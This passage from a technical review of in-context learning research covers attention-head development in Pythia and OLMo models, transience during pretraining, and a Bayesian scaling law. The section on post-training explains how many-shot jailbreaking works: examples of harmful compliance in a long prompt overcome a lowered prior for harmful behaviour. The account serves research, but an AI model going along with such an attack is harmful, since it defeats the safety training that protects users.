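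The order in which attention heads develop suggests a link between language models and the laboratory results. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their laboratory work with characters, where successive strategies used parts of the same circuit.

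These heads may instead do both jobs, with their induction scores falling only because they attend to more things. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy. Suppressing induction heads during training would directly test whether function vector heads still form without them. Accuracy on prompts with examples began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before the function vector heads appeared, so something other than function vector heads must support the early improvement.

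*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) follows a different circuit through the pretraining of OLMo-2, an open language model released with checkpoints (copies saved during training). The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights could both copy a label that recurs in the prompt at their earliest checkpoints, after 21 billion and 42 billion tokens respectively. The ability to find a label through the item's class came last. The larger model could do this after 630 billion tokens, with 67% accuracy, and the smaller one never could. Each result rests on only thirty prompts of each kind, but simple copying also came first in the Pythia results.

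### Signs of transience during pretraining

In both the Pythia and OLMo-2 results, the abilities grow over time, so neither shows transience. To look for transience, researchers have to test whether a language model gets worse at learning from prompts as pretraining continues.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured accuracy with random and abstract labels at 17 checkpoints of several open models. They counted competition whenever one accuracy rose and the other fell by more than one percentage point each between successive checkpoints. All the models showed some competition, and a few showed it more than half the time.

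This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two accuracies that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Wang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.59 between the intensity of competition and final in-context learning ability, so models with less intense competition tended to end up better at in-context learning. But the correlation is based on about a dozen models that differ in size, data and training schedule, so it can't show that competition harms in-context learning. In the Pythia family, where only size varied, larger models generally showed less intense competition. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has enough capacity to keep the two abilities separate.

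*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests this more directly by following OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion through pretraining. It uses eight sentiment and topic datasets with flipped labels, so that memorized associations and the examples in the prompt give different answers. During pretraining, the models "hop" between following memorized patterns and learning from the context. In other tests, they hop between learning from the examples and repeating an answer that all the examples share. The larger OLMo3 model consistently generalized better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion.

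This is the closest known counterpart to transience in a language model. It shows that more pretraining can make a model worse at using its prompt, even at a very large scale. But in the small networks, generalization usually rose once and then declined slowly as memorizing took over, while these models go back and forth. A model near a boundary between strategies might do this if each new batch of data pushed it slightly one way or the other. The changes could equally come from the mix of training data or the learning rate. Comparing two checkpoints also can't show a trend, because the researchers chose which two to compare.

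### A Bayesian law and the effect of post-training

The models that most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train a finished language model further to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose a formula that separates what such training does to a model's prior from what it does to the model's knowledge of each task. In its simplest form, the probability of the next example after $T$ examples of a behaviour is

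$$p = \frac{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,cT+1} + \rho_-\,P_-^{\,cT+1}}{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,cT} + \rho_-\,P_-^{\,cT}}.$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior probability of the behaviour in the prompt, and $P_+$ is the probability that behaviour gives to its own examples. The symbols with a minus sign are the same quantities for the alternatives. The constant $c$ measures how much the model learns from each example.

Suppose that $P_+$ is 0.9, $P_-$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 1, and that safety training lowers the prior probability of a harmful behaviour from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

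| Examples of the behaviour | Prior of 1 in 100 | Prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. In Arora and colleagues' explanation, the attack works because making harmful behaviour a hundred times less probable beforehand delays it by only about two examples. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) with the version trained to follow instructions. According to the fitted formula, post-training had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back.

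Small models trained on artificial text gave more mixed results. Light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, but heavier fine-tuning also changed what the models knew about the disfavoured tasks. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed what the models knew even about the task it was meant to favour.

The formula doesn't establish that language models are Bayesian, and Arora and colleagues don't claim it does. On artificial text, it was the best of four formulas at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. On seven Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion weights, it fitted about as well as the three formulas with no Bayesian basis, with an average error of 0.163 compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for the others. The failed martingale tests also count against exact Bayesian behaviour in language models. The formula assumes a fixed list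 of behaviours that the model already knows, so it describes a memorizing predictor, and a good fit can't show whether a model has learned something new from its prompt.

Post-training also changes the results of the label experiments. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning arbitrary labels, by 9.6 percentage points in the smallest version, but worse at following flipped ones. Even with every label flipped, no version of Flan-PaLM fell below chance accuracy. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened both task learning and task recognition, but recognition more. On the Bayesian account, a stronger prior would take more examples to overturn, and Wei and colleagues used only 16 per class in this test.

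### What natural text leaves out

The main quantities in the laboratory experiments, such as the number of tasks, have no clear meaning for natural text. To count tasks, one would have to decide whether translating into French and translating into Spanish are one task or two. Kwon and colleagues point out that researchers use "task diversity" in two senses, as the number of tasks of one kind and as the number of different kinds. A web corpus has a great deal of both, and researchers can't set either to a chosen value. Even if they have the full training text, they can't show that a task is absent by searching for phrases.

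Closely related tasks make results hard to interpret even when the researcher writes all of them. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trains models on up to 16 kinds of integer problem and tests them on others, such as finding the number before a given one. To check whether diversity itself helps, it includes models trained without the most similar tasks (finding the next number and subtracting). Another control gives each of the 16 tasks as much training as each task gets in the 8-task runs. No one could be as sure of removing every closely related task from web text.

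Neither the list of training tasks nor the distribution behind them is known for a large language model. The memorizing predictor has no formula without the list, nor does the generalizing predictor without the distribution, so the model's relative distance from the two is undefined. Tests with flipped or abstract labels serve as substitutes, but they measure only whether an answer follows the prompt, not whether it is the best possible inference from it.

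| Laboratory finding | Nearest evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Networks can recognize a stored task or learn from the prompt | Random and abstract labels separate similar abilities, but the categories are familiar |
| The balance can change as the context grows | GPT-4 moves from ordinary to biased addition |
| An internal vector identifies the task | Task and function vectors control answers in many models |
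| Successive strategies share parts | Some function vector heads begin as induction heads |
| Generalization can be transient | OLMo3 and Apertus move back and forth between memorized patterns and the prompt |
| Generalizing requires a minimum number of tasks | None known |
| More tasks make generalization last longer | None known |
| Loss and complexity predict when a network switches | None known |

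Testing the last three findings requires varying the number of tasks, and no published experiment appears to have done this while pretraining a language model on natural text. Researchers could do it without having to count natural tasks by mixing sequences from a known list of Markov chains into ordinary web text. They could train several models, changing only the length of the list, and test each checkpoint on chains from the list and on new ones. Both predictors would be known for the Markov data, so the relative distance would be well defined. The experiment would show whether thresholds and transience still occur when a network is also learning a language, but not whether the model treats translation or arithmetic the same way.
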